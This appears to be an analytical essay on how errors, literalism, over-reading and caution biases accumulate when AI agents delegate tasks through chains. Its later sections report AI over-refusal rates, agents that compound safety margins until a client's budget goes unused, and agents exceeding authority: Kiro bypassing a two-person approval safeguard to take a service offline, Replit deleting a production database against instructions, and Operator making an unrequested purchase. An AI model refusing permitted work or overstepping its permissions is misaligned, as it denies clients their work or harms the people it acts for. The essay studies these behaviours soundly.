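The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Results after the first round trip did not reliably predict later results. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

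All five models in the table retained more than the constant rate predicts. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, but a steady loss of only 3.3% per round trip would have produced its score of 71.5%. Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions for four models from the same family. GPT-5.4's score kept falling, from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100. That is a loss of about 0.5% per round trip, less than a tenth of the initial rate.

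Differences in fragility between documents probably explain much of the slowdown, as they did in the example with 50 requirements. Of the 19 models, 17 could edit Python code through all 20 interactions with almost no loss, while documents in most other fields degraded badly. An average over many documents falls quickly while the fragile ones deteriorate, then more slowly. The longer test also reused the same few edits, and an edit can't destroy content that is already gone. However, Laban and colleagues note that new errors kept appearing even when the edits repeated.

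Only some of this loss was omission. Laban and colleagues counted the parts of each document before and after a round trip and found that weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly left it in place but got it wrong. The score falls in either case and, like other unsigned scores, doesn't show the direction of an error.

Laban and colleagues tested four models with a basic set of tools for reading, writing and running code. The models ended about 6 points lower on average than they did without the tools, though a more carefully designed agent might do better.

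The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for later ones. Later models probably do better, since GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, retained only 14.7% after 20 interactions.

### Rare large mistakes

Average scores in DELEGATE-52 fall smoothly, but individual documents degrade much less regularly. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's. In most round trips, the document came back nearly intact.

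About 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one critical failure within 20 interactions. If its smaller errors were spread evenly over all runs, final scores would be about 95% for runs without a critical failure and would average about 53% for runs with one. Few documents would score near the reported average of 71.5%.

The timing of these failures supports the idea that some documents are more fragile than others. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of first round trips. If that rate had stayed constant, 78% of runs would have had one by the end, but only 55% did. Among runs with no critical failure in the first 14 interactions, only about 5% had their first in each later round trip.

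Both growth laws remain formally correct when mistakes are rare and large, because the formulas for the average and the variance don't depend on the shape of the distribution. But the results describe any particular chain less well. Suppose that a layer usually passes on the client's spending ceiling unchanged but, once in 100 restatements, moves it by $30,000, up or down with equal probability. The standard deviation per layer is $30,000 × √0.01 = $3,000, the same as in the original spending example, and after 25 layers it is again $15,000. Yet 78% of chains contain no error, most of the others are off by exactly $30,000, and none is off by $15,000.

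For the same standard deviation, rare large errors are more likely than frequent small ones to push a short chain past a limit, but less likely to do so in a long chain. If every layer moves the ceiling by $3,000 in a random direction, a chain needs at least seven layers to bring $100,000 down to the $80,000 limit. A rare error of $30,000 can do so in the first layer, and after four layers about 2% of chains have crossed the limit this way. By 25 layers, about 11% of chains have crossed it through rare errors and 17% through frequent small ones.

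If the large mistakes all go in one direction, they create a bias. If each layer has a probability q of making such a mistake, the crossover depth is (1−q)/q, whatever the size of the mistake. For q = 1%, that is 99 layers, roughly the depth at which one mistake is expected. Even at that depth, 37% of chains contain no large mistake, so the bias is visible only across many chains.

A list of requirements can also lose many items at once, for example when an agent omits a whole section of a brief. If the 50 requirements come in ten sections of five, and each layer has a 3% chance of dropping each section, ten layers still lose about 13 requirements on average. But the standard deviation rises from 3 to 7, so the loss is much harder to predict.

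The square-root law fails if very large errors are common enough. Suppose the probability of an error larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−a), with a between 1 and 2. The variance is then infinite, and the typical total of unbiased errors grows as d^(1/a) instead of √d. For a = 1.5, this is about d^0.67. Real briefs can contain very large errors, such as an extra zero that turns $100,000 into $1,000,000. Estimating the exponent a would require records of many such mistakes.

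A sudden failure can also begin with small errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a manager and a subordinate who exchange slightly garbled instructions and reports. In eight of ten runs of 100 periods, the manager's control held up for a while and then collapsed at an unpredictable time. The collapses appeared only after the researchers added the assumption, based on older experiments with human memory, that a poor request for information produces a disproportionately poor answer. Under that assumption, small errors can amplify each other, as they do when the retention factor is above 1.

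Rare mistakes are also easy to miss in testing. In the spending example, 71 handoffs were enough to detect the bias. But if a layer makes a serious mistake once in 100 handoffs, there is a 49% chance that 71 handoffs will contain none. An engineer needs about 300 handoffs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and many more to learn whether such mistakes tend in the same direction.

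## Literal reading and over-reading of instructions

Most of these experiments show how much a text changes, but not which habits of interpretation would push every restatement in the same direction. The two obvious candidates are reading a brief literally, without regard to its purpose, and adding requirements that nobody stated. Either habit can spoil a single handoff, but it biases a long chain only if it recurs across layers in the same direction.

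### Four tests for a bias

In the additive model, b is a shift that every layer makes on every task and in every run. A habit of interpretation must therefore meet four conditions to count as this kind of bias.

| Test | What must be true | If it isn't, the habit produces |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The habit has the same direction when the same chain runs again | Noise or run-level bias |
| Generality | The habit has the same direction on different tasks | Task-level bias |
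| Renewal | The habit acts again on a brief that already shows its effects | A one-time shift |
| Agreement | The models at other layers have the same habit | Biases that partly cancel |

A habit that fails a test can still do harm, as task-level bias does, but in a long chain it does much less harm if it fails the renewal test. Suppose the first agent lowers the client's spending ceiling by $1,000, and each of 25 layers adds noise of $3,000 but no further bias. That reduction would account for only 0.4% of the squared error at the end, compared with 74% if every layer repeated it.

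Using models with opposite biases also helps. Suppose one model lowers the ceiling by an average of $1,000 and another raises it by the same amount. If they take turns, the accumulated bias returns to zero after every second layer. If the model for each brief is picked at random, the difference between them acts as extra noise and increases σ from $3,000 to $3,162.

### One brief through four layers

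People routinely mean more than they say. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises the philosopher Paul Grice's account of this. Listeners assume a speaker is cooperative, so they expect her to say enough, be truthful, keep to the point and be clear. If the literal meaning of her words falls short of these expectations, they infer a further meaning, called an implicature.

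Suppose the client writes, "Find some venues for our conference. Most of our 200 members come by train." The second sentence would be irrelevant unless she wanted a venue near a station. "Some" strictly means at least one, but she presumably wants several to choose from.

*Literal reading* means following an instruction's words and dropping the purpose they imply. *Over-reading* means adding requirements that nobody stated. The client's words imply looking near a station, so doing that isn't over-reading. The table shows how four layers might change her request under each habit.

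| Depth | Literal reading | Over-reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find one or more conference venues for 200 people. | Find several hotels near a station for a 200-person conference. |
| 2 | (copied word for word) | … with catering on site. |
| 3 | Search the venue database for conference listings with a capacity of at least 200. | … and bedrooms for everyone attending. |
| 4 | (copied word for word) | … rated four stars or higher. |

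When each agent follows its instructions literally, the first treats the remark about trains as background and accepts a single venue. The third turns the brief into a database search, but the conference needs 200 seats, and a venue's listed capacity may be for a standing reception.

When each layer over-reads its instructions, it adds one requirement, beginning with the change from venues to hotels. Each addition is sensible enough by itself, but the client asked for none of them. If each one ruled out a third of the suitable venues, independently of the others, only about 20% would remain after four layers.

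### When the habits act again

An agent that copies a brief word for word adds no further error, however literally it reads the brief. In the example, literal reading adds error only at the first layer, where an agent rewrites the request, and at the third, where an agent splits off a search.

The first layer loses purposes that the client's words implied. She implied only a few, so these losses must eventually stop, like the loss of requirements from a fixed list. The third layer's mistake is different because it involves listed capacity, which the client never mentioned. An agent can create a new gap between words and purpose whenever it rewords or divides a task, so losses of this kind have no natural limit.

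Copying therefore delays the crossover. Suppose that one layer in five rewrites the brief and the others copy it unchanged. Each rewriting lowers the spending ceiling by an average of $1,000, with noise of $3,000. Accumulated bias still catches up with accumulated noise at the ninth rewriting, but that now happens at layer 45. If each layer instead has a one-in-five chance of rewriting the brief, the crossover comes at layer 49, because variation in the number of rewritings adds noise.

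Over-reading is less dependent on rewording, since an agent can copy a brief exactly and still append a requirement. It may still slow down, because an agent that adds details until a brief seems complete will add fewer to one that earlier agents have already filled in. Suppose agents expect six details beyond those the client gave, and each layer supplies a third of whatever is missing. The total number of added details averages 2 after one layer and 4.8 after four, and it approaches 6. This is the retention model with s = 2/3. The limit would not apply if agents kept thinking of new requirements to suit each new wording.

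### Tests of implied meaning

Recent tests show that language models sometimes read instructions too literally and sometimes read too much into them. The view that they often default to literal readings when meaning depends on context predates the current models, and *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) cites several earlier studies for it.

*DRInQ* (2026) tested how well twelve models from five families identified what a speaker implied by a question. Human annotators averaged 89%, while most of the models scored around 60%. The models included GPT-4o and o3, which are now several generations old, so the size of the gap is mainly of historical interest.

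The kinds of error are more informative than the score, because a model can score low on implied meaning by inferring too much as well as too little. In one case, a model attributed a parent's "sheepish" expression to regret over an earlier decision, whereas the annotators saw only awkwardness about repeating a request. Some of the models' other readings fitted the context but required assumptions that people don't usually make.

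*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence of a bias toward literal reading. It reports that models that reason before answering tend to read "some" and "or" literally, so that "some" may include all and "or" may include both. It concludes that users may get answers that are technically correct but miss what they meant. Agents often reason before they delegate, so they could also read a brief too literally. But the experiments tested how models understood particular words, not how they restated a task.

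A model may understand a request and still take it literally. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) told a model to keep as many of its objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them. Giving away exactly one counted as exploiting a loophole. The paper separately checked whether the model understood what the user wanted, and found that models exploited the loophole in some examples but not others. This kind of literalism depends on a conflict between two instructions, so it would probably affect some tasks much more than others. For instance, a subagent told to save money might treat "some venues" as one venue, while a subagent without that instruction might not.

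The most relevant test of incomplete instructions, *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), found little literalism. A GPT model, a Claude model and a Gemini model followed building instructions from two fictional speakers. Pragmatic Pia left out details that a listener could infer from context, while Literal Lisa meant only what she said. When the instructions were complete, all three models were more than 95% accurate with either speaker. When Pia left something out, GPT filled the gap as she intended in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%.

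Lisa meant her words literally, so this habit led the models to over-read her and make frequent errors. Their actions became more erratic, but they kept favouring the interpretation that seemed plausible in context, even after their guesses had repeatedly turned out wrong.

A model can also ignore the words in favour of something more familiar. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, describes models that overlooked changes of tense, missed alterations to well-known passages, and chose one meaning where several were possible. These mistakes are more like the pull toward a fixed point than like literal reading or over-reading, because the model replaces an unusual text with a more typical one.

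### What developers ask for and what they report

The leading developers ask their models to avoid both habits. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, tells them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording (OpenAI, October 2025 version). It also forbids them to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, a model may advise a user about difficulties with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative.

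Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one may be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. If a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask.

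These norms may be less effective in a chain. Anthropic treats an orchestrating Claude as the operator or user of its subagents. A subagent that looks for the purpose behind its brief is therefore looking for the orchestrator's purpose, and can learn the client's purpose only if the brief conveys it. OpenAI requires subagents, and any agents they start, to stay within the scope the user agreed to. That limits what they may do, but it doesn't ensure that they know why the client wants the work done.

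One of OpenAI's defaults could create a fixed point that briefs drift toward. When instructions are ambiguous, its models should generally assume that the user's goals resemble those of an average, reasonable person. The default must not override an explicit instruction, so the first agent should follow a client's clear request for something unusual. But if that agent rewords the request vaguely, the next agent may apply the default and move the brief toward what most clients want.

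Stated norms are also only a target. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that production models do not yet fully follow the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 revision concern other subjects, such as teenage users and false premises.

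Anthropic's advice to developers shows that its models have tended both to read instructions literally and to over-read them. Its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models warned that they followed instructions more precisely than their predecessors, so customers who wanted "above and beyond" behaviour might have to ask for it. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current models, describes a tendency in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to add files, abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that the model took instructions literally where earlier models had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, and *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* gives users a similar warning. *Prompting best practices* also lists literal instruction following among the points to watch in Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

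The comparison with models that skipped parts of an instruction suggests that a literal agent may lose the purpose of a brief but omit fewer of its stated requirements. That would be an improvement for a client who has written down everything that matters to her.

These reports are useful because Anthropic can observe its models in many kinds of work. But they give no rates for the behaviour, and they mostly concern how a model carries out a task rather than how it writes a brief for another agent.

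### Additions to delegated queries

The most direct evidence of over-reading in delegation comes from Stojanovska and colleagues, whose orchestrator turned a question about a novel into one about a song. They had a language model compare the user's request with the first query sent for each book and identify anything the orchestrator had added. The request did not say the titles were books, so even the word "novel" counted as an addition.

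The most common additions were the medium (such as "novel" or "film") and the author. GPT-5 added the most, specifying the medium in up to 98% of its queries about older books when it had to delegate. Orchestrators added more to their briefs than single agents did to their own web searches.

Whether an addition was correct depended mainly on whether the book was older than the model's training data. The table shows the percentage of added mediums that were correct when the orchestrator had to delegate.

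| Model | Older books | New books |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 22% |

When GPT-5 worked as a single agent, it guessed the medium of new books correctly 63% of the time. A wrong guess also does less harm in a single agent's search, because the agent can still see the original question. When GPT-5 delegated a question about *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, it asked a subagent for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent answered 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer.

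An added detail counts as deviation only if it changes what the brief asks for. In another case, an orchestrator correctly added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book.

The effect on accuracy was consistent with this. GPT-5's score fell from 0.95 alone to 0.93 with delegation for older books, and from 0.91 to 0.60 for new books, though hidden page failures may also have contributed to the larger drop. Claude's score for new books fell only from 0.90 to 0.81, although none of the mediums it added were correct. Either it added them less often or its subagents recovered from them more often.

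### How the two habits fare on the tests

Neither habit has clearly passed all four tests.

| Test | Literal reading | Over-reading |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Unmeasured for briefs | Probably passes for GPT-5 on older books |
| Generality | Probably fails | Passes for the number of additions, but not for their effect |
| Renewal | Possible only where a layer rewrites or splits the task; unmeasured | Plausible, but unmeasured |
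| Agreement | Fails across Claude versions | Partly passes; chains of different models unmeasured |

Stojanovska and colleagues did not report repeated runs of the same request, but GPT-5's 98% rate limits how much its runs could vary. If GPT-5 adds a medium with an average probability of 98%, two independent runs would agree on whether to add one for at least 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, of the books, though they might add different media. The building experiment suggests that literal reading is rare, since at most 2% to 11% of the models' responses to Pia's incomplete instructions could have been literal. According to Anthropic's guide, when Claude is asked to suggest changes, it will only "sometimes" suggest them without making them.

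Literal reading seems to depend on the task. Models that reason first may read "some" literally, but models also readily fill gaps in building instructions and miss the exact wording of altered literary passages. This fits a bias specific to each task better than one shared by all tasks. Over-reading is more consistent than literal reading in the number of additions, but not in the harm they do. The same tendency to add was nearly harmless for older books but misleading for new ones.

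All four models in the delegation experiment made wrong additions to queries about new books, which suggests that over-reading is not limited to one developer. But each orchestrator delegated only to another copy of the same model, so the experiment did not test chains of different models. Literal reading differs even between successive Claude versions, so a chain that combines Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 might contain both habits, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel out. A narrow reading could offset a broad one on a scale such as the breadth of a search, but an added requirement for four-star hotels would not restore a client's dropped request to be near a station.

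The renewal test is the most important gap in the evidence because it determines whether either habit grows with depth, which can't be observed in a single layer of delegation. An engineer could run the test without building a long chain by giving an agent two versions of the same brief, the client's original and one that an earlier agent has already expanded, and counting the unstated requirements the agent adds to each. Equal numbers would indicate steady growth. But in the example where agents expect six extra details, the agent would add an average of 2 to the original and 1.3 to the expanded version. For literal reading, the engineer could compare how much of the client's purpose is lost when an agent copies a brief, rewrites it or divides it into subtasks.

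## Added caution and lost caution

Caution is the most plausible habit to recur at every layer. An agent trying to keep the client within her spending limit may pass on a slightly lower figure, and the next agent, which sees only that figure, may lower it again. However, the evidence is mixed. Language models refuse harmless requests, and many tend towards inaction, but they also state findings more broadly than their sources do and sometimes take unauthorised actions.

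### A margin on top of a margin

Suppose each agent holds back 10% of the ceiling it receives, as a reserve against overspending. The client's $100,000 becomes $90,000 in the first brief, $81,000 in the second and $72,900 in the third, which is below the $80,000 at which her project becomes unworkable. The fifth agent passes on about $59,000.

A single reserve makes sense. If the agent that spends the money might overshoot by 10%, a ceiling of $90,000 keeps the total within $99,000. But that risk arises only once, when the money is spent, and the chain has allowed for it five times. With a ceiling of $59,000, even the same overshoot brings the total to only about $65,000, so at least $35,000 of the client's budget goes unused.

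Safety margins also differ from ordinary mistakes in that they all lower the spending limit, so margins of different sizes don't cancel. If each layer holds back either 5% or 15%, with equal probability, the average ceiling after five layers is still about $59,000, with a standard deviation of only about $7,400. Bias accounts for 80% of the squared error at the first layer and 97% at the fifth. Even if every agent chose the smaller margin, the final ceiling would be about $77,400.

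A cautious agent might tighten several limits at once, for example by lowering the budget and setting an earlier deadline. The more limits it tightened, the less the other quantities in the brief would delay the crossover.

The margins stop compounding if an agent can tell that the figure already includes a margin. The ceiling may also level off if agents start to find it implausibly low. Suppose each agent cuts the ceiling by 10% and then moves it a fifth of the way back toward $95,000, which it considers normal for such a conference. The ceiling then approaches about $68,000 instead of zero.

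All of this depends on agents trimming the limits they pass on, and nobody appears to have measured how often they do. Researchers have paid more attention to three other forms of caution: refusing a task, attaching caveats to what the agent passes on, and preferring inaction where the client would have acted.

### Unnecessary refusal

XSTest, a benchmark from 2024, pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones of similar structure to see whether a model refuses both. OR-Bench, from the same year, uses harmless prompts that look unsafe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran these and two other benchmarks on 21 open-weight models, most of them small and now several generations old. On OR-Bench, refusal rates for harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% across the models. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of them, including a request for help with a website about freedom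 of speech, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80%. On XSTest, the same two models refused 4.22% and 0.44%.

If each of five layers had an independent 11% chance of refusing, only about 55% of these tasks would get through the chain. The real figure is probably much closer to 89%, the share that survives the first layer, because a model that accepts a brief will usually accept a restatement of it on the same subject. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the models react to surface signals and not to the purpose of the request, so further refusals become likely mainly when a layer introduces a risky-looking word.

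Combining different models makes this problem worse, because a task fails if any model in the chain refuses it. If two models each refuse 10% of tasks and their refusals don't overlap, a chain containing both fails on 20%.

A refusal is at least easy to notice, because the parent agent receives a message that the work was not done and can reword the brief or tell the client. The parent agent receives no such message when a ceiling has fallen to $59,000.

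### Preference for inaction

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm from an action more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people. Most models, unlike the people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

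404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second tendency with a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the patterns held across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. However, the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o did not share the tendency to answer "no".

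In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Someone who cares about the outcome should act in only one version. A model that does nothing in both shows omission bias, and one that intervenes in both shows action bias.

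| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% |

Ten of the 13 models tested leaned toward inaction, while Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o leaned toward action. The rates probably overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary decisions, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. Eight of the models chose inaction in both versions of these scenarios 30% of the time on average, compared with about 12% for a sample of the excluded scenarios.

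Inaction is always the "no" answer in this design, so the test can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". A preference for the word might not affect a brief, which is rarely a yes-or-no question. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that a model's moral judgements could shift when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

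Even a real preference for inaction can push the client's spending in either direction. An inactive agent spends nothing when a venue's offer lapses unless someone confirms it, but spends the money by failing to cancel when a booking goes ahead by default. Measured in dollars, this is task-level bias, and its sign depends on the default. Between layers, such an agent may copy the brief unchanged, which adds no new deviation.

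A chain of agents could still drift toward inaction if each agent weakened the task when rewording it. In a hypothetical chain, one agent might turn "book a venue" into "recommend a venue", and the next might turn that into "list possible venues". This would end after a few layers because a task can only be weakened so far.

### Caveats that disappear

Besides instructions, a brief often contains findings, such as what the parent agent has established and how certain it is. The best evidence on summaries suggests that these findings are more likely to lose qualifications than to accumulate them as they pass from agent to agent.

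Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made a claim about a whole category of people or things without saying how many of them it applied to, described a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that specified doses of a diabetes drug had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a particular group of young patients, but LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

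Unlike most studies discussed so far, this one recorded changes in both directions. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had broad conclusions and 80 had restricted ones. The table shows how many of each kind changed when a model received a simple request for a summary. The last column shows the result of applying the same rates of change repeatedly, as in the earlier example of agents that swap "must" and "should".

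| Model | Restricted to broad (of 80) | Broad to restricted (of 20) | Broad after one summary | Broad in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 89% | 90% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 46% | 71% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | 41% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | 40% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 31% | 54% |

The long-run figures are rough, because changes from broad to restricted are rare and only 20 abstracts could show them. They also assume that a model treats another model's summary just as it treats a scientist's abstract. But they suggest that most of the shift to broad conclusions would happen early. At ChatGPT-4o's rates, the share of broad conclusions would rise from 20% to 65% after one summary and 76% after two, and then hardly change.

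Peters and Chin-Yee's regression found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the original abstracts. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 22 conclusions broader and only 2 narrower, which would be very unlikely if it were equally likely to do either. Claude was more faithful than most of the other models, but it may still have been biased.

The bias was stable when the researchers repeated the test on several models. For 100 full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a simple request. Setting the temperature to zero instead of 0.7 reduced the odds by 76%, so temperature evidently affected the bias of these summaries as well as their noise.

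A summary can also become more cautious in its wording while stating a finding more broadly than the source did. The broad conclusions often contained words such as "may" or "suggests", even though the models had removed the limits on whom or what the finding covered. Counting hedging words would therefore be a poor measure of whether a chain preserves its caveats.

### Agents that exceed their authority

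Agents can also lose caution in what they do. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In 44 of them, permissions or decisions that a user had delegated for one purpose extended to broader activities. The agent was highly autonomous in 28 of these 44 cases.

In one such case, Amazon's Kiro programming agent inherited an engineer's access rights when it was assigned to fix a bug. Those rights let it bypass a safeguard for human engineers, which required two people to approve production changes. Kiro deleted and recreated part of the system, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

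A larger group of 261 incidents involved agents that went beyond the current request. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Replit's programming agent deleted a company's production database although the user had told it to make no changes, an incident that Wang and colleagues class as a failure of control. The unrequested additions that Anthropic reported in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are a milder form of the same behaviour.

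These incidents show that agents can exceed their instructions, but not that they usually err in that direction. An agent that deletes a database is more likely to make the news than one that keeps asking for permission to book a venue. Wang and colleagues also excluded cases without an actual failure or harm, and caution that their counts describe reported incidents, not how common each failure is.

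Delegation might make the problem worse if each agent passes all of its access to its subagents. A subagent that only needs to read venue prices could then also spend the client's money. The danger exists if no layer reduces the access, even if none expands it.

### Cautious content and bold action

The same agent can be cautious in its wording and bold in its actions. It could lower the client's ceiling to $90,000 and then book a venue without asking her. The lower ceiling doesn't compensate for the unauthorised booking. A single caution score that combined the two might show no change, so an engineer would need to measure limits and permissions separately.

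Existing measurements support treating added caution and lost caution as separate. Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, the rate at which a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to the rate at which it complied with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03). Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe responses to 11.70% of the harmful ones. These results come from conversation, so they don't show how a model's refusals relate to what it does with tools.

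Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training probably causes both omission bias and the tendency to answer "no". Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may make summaries too broad, because raters tend to prefer confident answers that apply widely, but they did not test this. If both explanations are right, similar kinds of training make models more hesitant about moral decisions and less careful about scientific claims.

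### Changes between model generations

The rate of unnecessary refusal can't fall below zero, so training can shrink this bias but not reverse it. The rate was fairly stable within the model families that Al Hasan and Biswas followed. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about demographic groups, it was 6.62% for Llama-2-7B and 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it stayed low across the Qwen models. The researchers had too few generations to establish a statistically significant difference between families.

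Different training methods can also move the refusal rate for harmless requests in opposite directions. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that one method, SafeChain, reduced these refusals, while another, R2D, often increased them substantially. Developers of frontier models claim that each generation refuses fewer harmless requests, but *RefusalBench* (2026) notes that no shared body of evidence supports those claims for scientific tasks.

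The breadth of summaries has changed more. On the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which had broad conclusions, Claude 2 produced 19 broad summaries and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40. The count for OpenAI's models rose from 34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50 for GPT-4 Turbo and 65 for ChatGPT-4o, then fell to 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. Claude went from almost no bias to a clear bias toward broad summaries, while OpenAI's models all had that bias to varying degrees. All of these models are now old, so the figures are not a guide to current ones.

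The preference for inaction can reverse even within one generation of models. GPT-4o-mini chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma far more often than it chose action in both, while the larger GPT-4o leaned slightly toward action. Asking a model to think step by step can also reverse its preference. With that instruction, Gemma-3-12B's rate of inaction in both versions fell from 55.0% to 9.6%, and its rate of action in both rose from 0.9% to 23.4%. Averaged over the eight models that received the instruction, the two rates became almost equal, at 14.0% and 14.3%. Individual models still leaned one way or the other, so a chain built from any one of them could still be biased.

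### Which forms could accumulate

Judged by the four tests for a bias that builds up in proportion to depth, each form of caution has a different weakness.

| Form | Repeatability | Generality | Renewal | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter limits | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Likely if briefs hide earlier margins | Unmeasured |
| Refusal | Unmeasured in the 2026 audit | Fails, because it depends on the subject | Weak after the first layer | Same direction, but very different rates |
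| Caveats | Passes, but for losing them | Passes across scientific abstracts and articles | Limited, because few caveats remain | Mostly passes |
| Inaction | Unmeasured in the paired dilemmas | Fails in dollars, because it depends on the default | Weak if agents copy the brief | Fails, because some models lean toward action |

Agreement on inaction may be stronger among models with similar training. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) reports that four large proprietary models, all extensively trained on human preferences, tended to make the same choices in ambiguous dilemmas. But the more recent results from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show that leading models can lean in opposite directions.

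Tighter limits remain the best candidate for a bias that compounds, mainly because each layer can easily add another margin, and margins already added are hard to recognise in a bare figure. However, this form has the least direct evidence. Lost caveats have the most, but they would do most of their harm in the first few layers.

No published study appears to have measured any of the four forms through several layers of delegation. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) comes closest. It tested six frontier models as single agents and in pairs where one agent delegates to the other. For most of the models, delegation increased harmful behaviour, including on tasks they largely refused when asked directly. That is a loss of justified caution, but it was measured across only one handoff.

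*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the gradual weakening of a safety constraint in a multi-agent system "constraint drift", but offers a framework without measurements. The only long chains with a comparable result are the telephone games, in which toxicity fell to nearly zero. Those chains passed on ordinary texts, without spending limits or permissions that an agent could tighten or exceed.

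## What reduces each kind of error

If several agents restate the same brief independently, averaging their figures reduces noise but leaves bias unchanged. An engineer can reduce bias by estimating it and correcting for it, or by combining models that err in different directions. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimate, and combining models can't remove a bias they all share.

### Averaging several restatements

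Suppose that k agents at each layer read the same brief and restate the client's spending ceiling independently. Software then passes the average of their figures to the next layer. The average of k independent errors has a variance of σ²/k, but its bias is still b. After d layers,

mean squared error = d²b² + dσ²/k,

and the crossover depth falls from σ²/b² to σ²/(kb²).

In the spending example, using nine restatements per layer reduces each layer's noise from $3,000 to $1,000, which equals its bias. Accumulated bias then exceeds accumulated noise from the second layer onward, instead of from the tenth. The typical error falls by 55% for a single handoff, from $3,162 to $1,414. After 25 layers, it falls by only 13%, from $29,155 to $25,495, although the chain now needs 225 restatements instead of 25.

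Averaging also makes a long chain's failure more predictable, but doesn't prevent it. The ceiling still falls to the client's limit of $80,000 after about 20 layers on average, but the standard deviation shrinks from about 13 layers to about 4.5.

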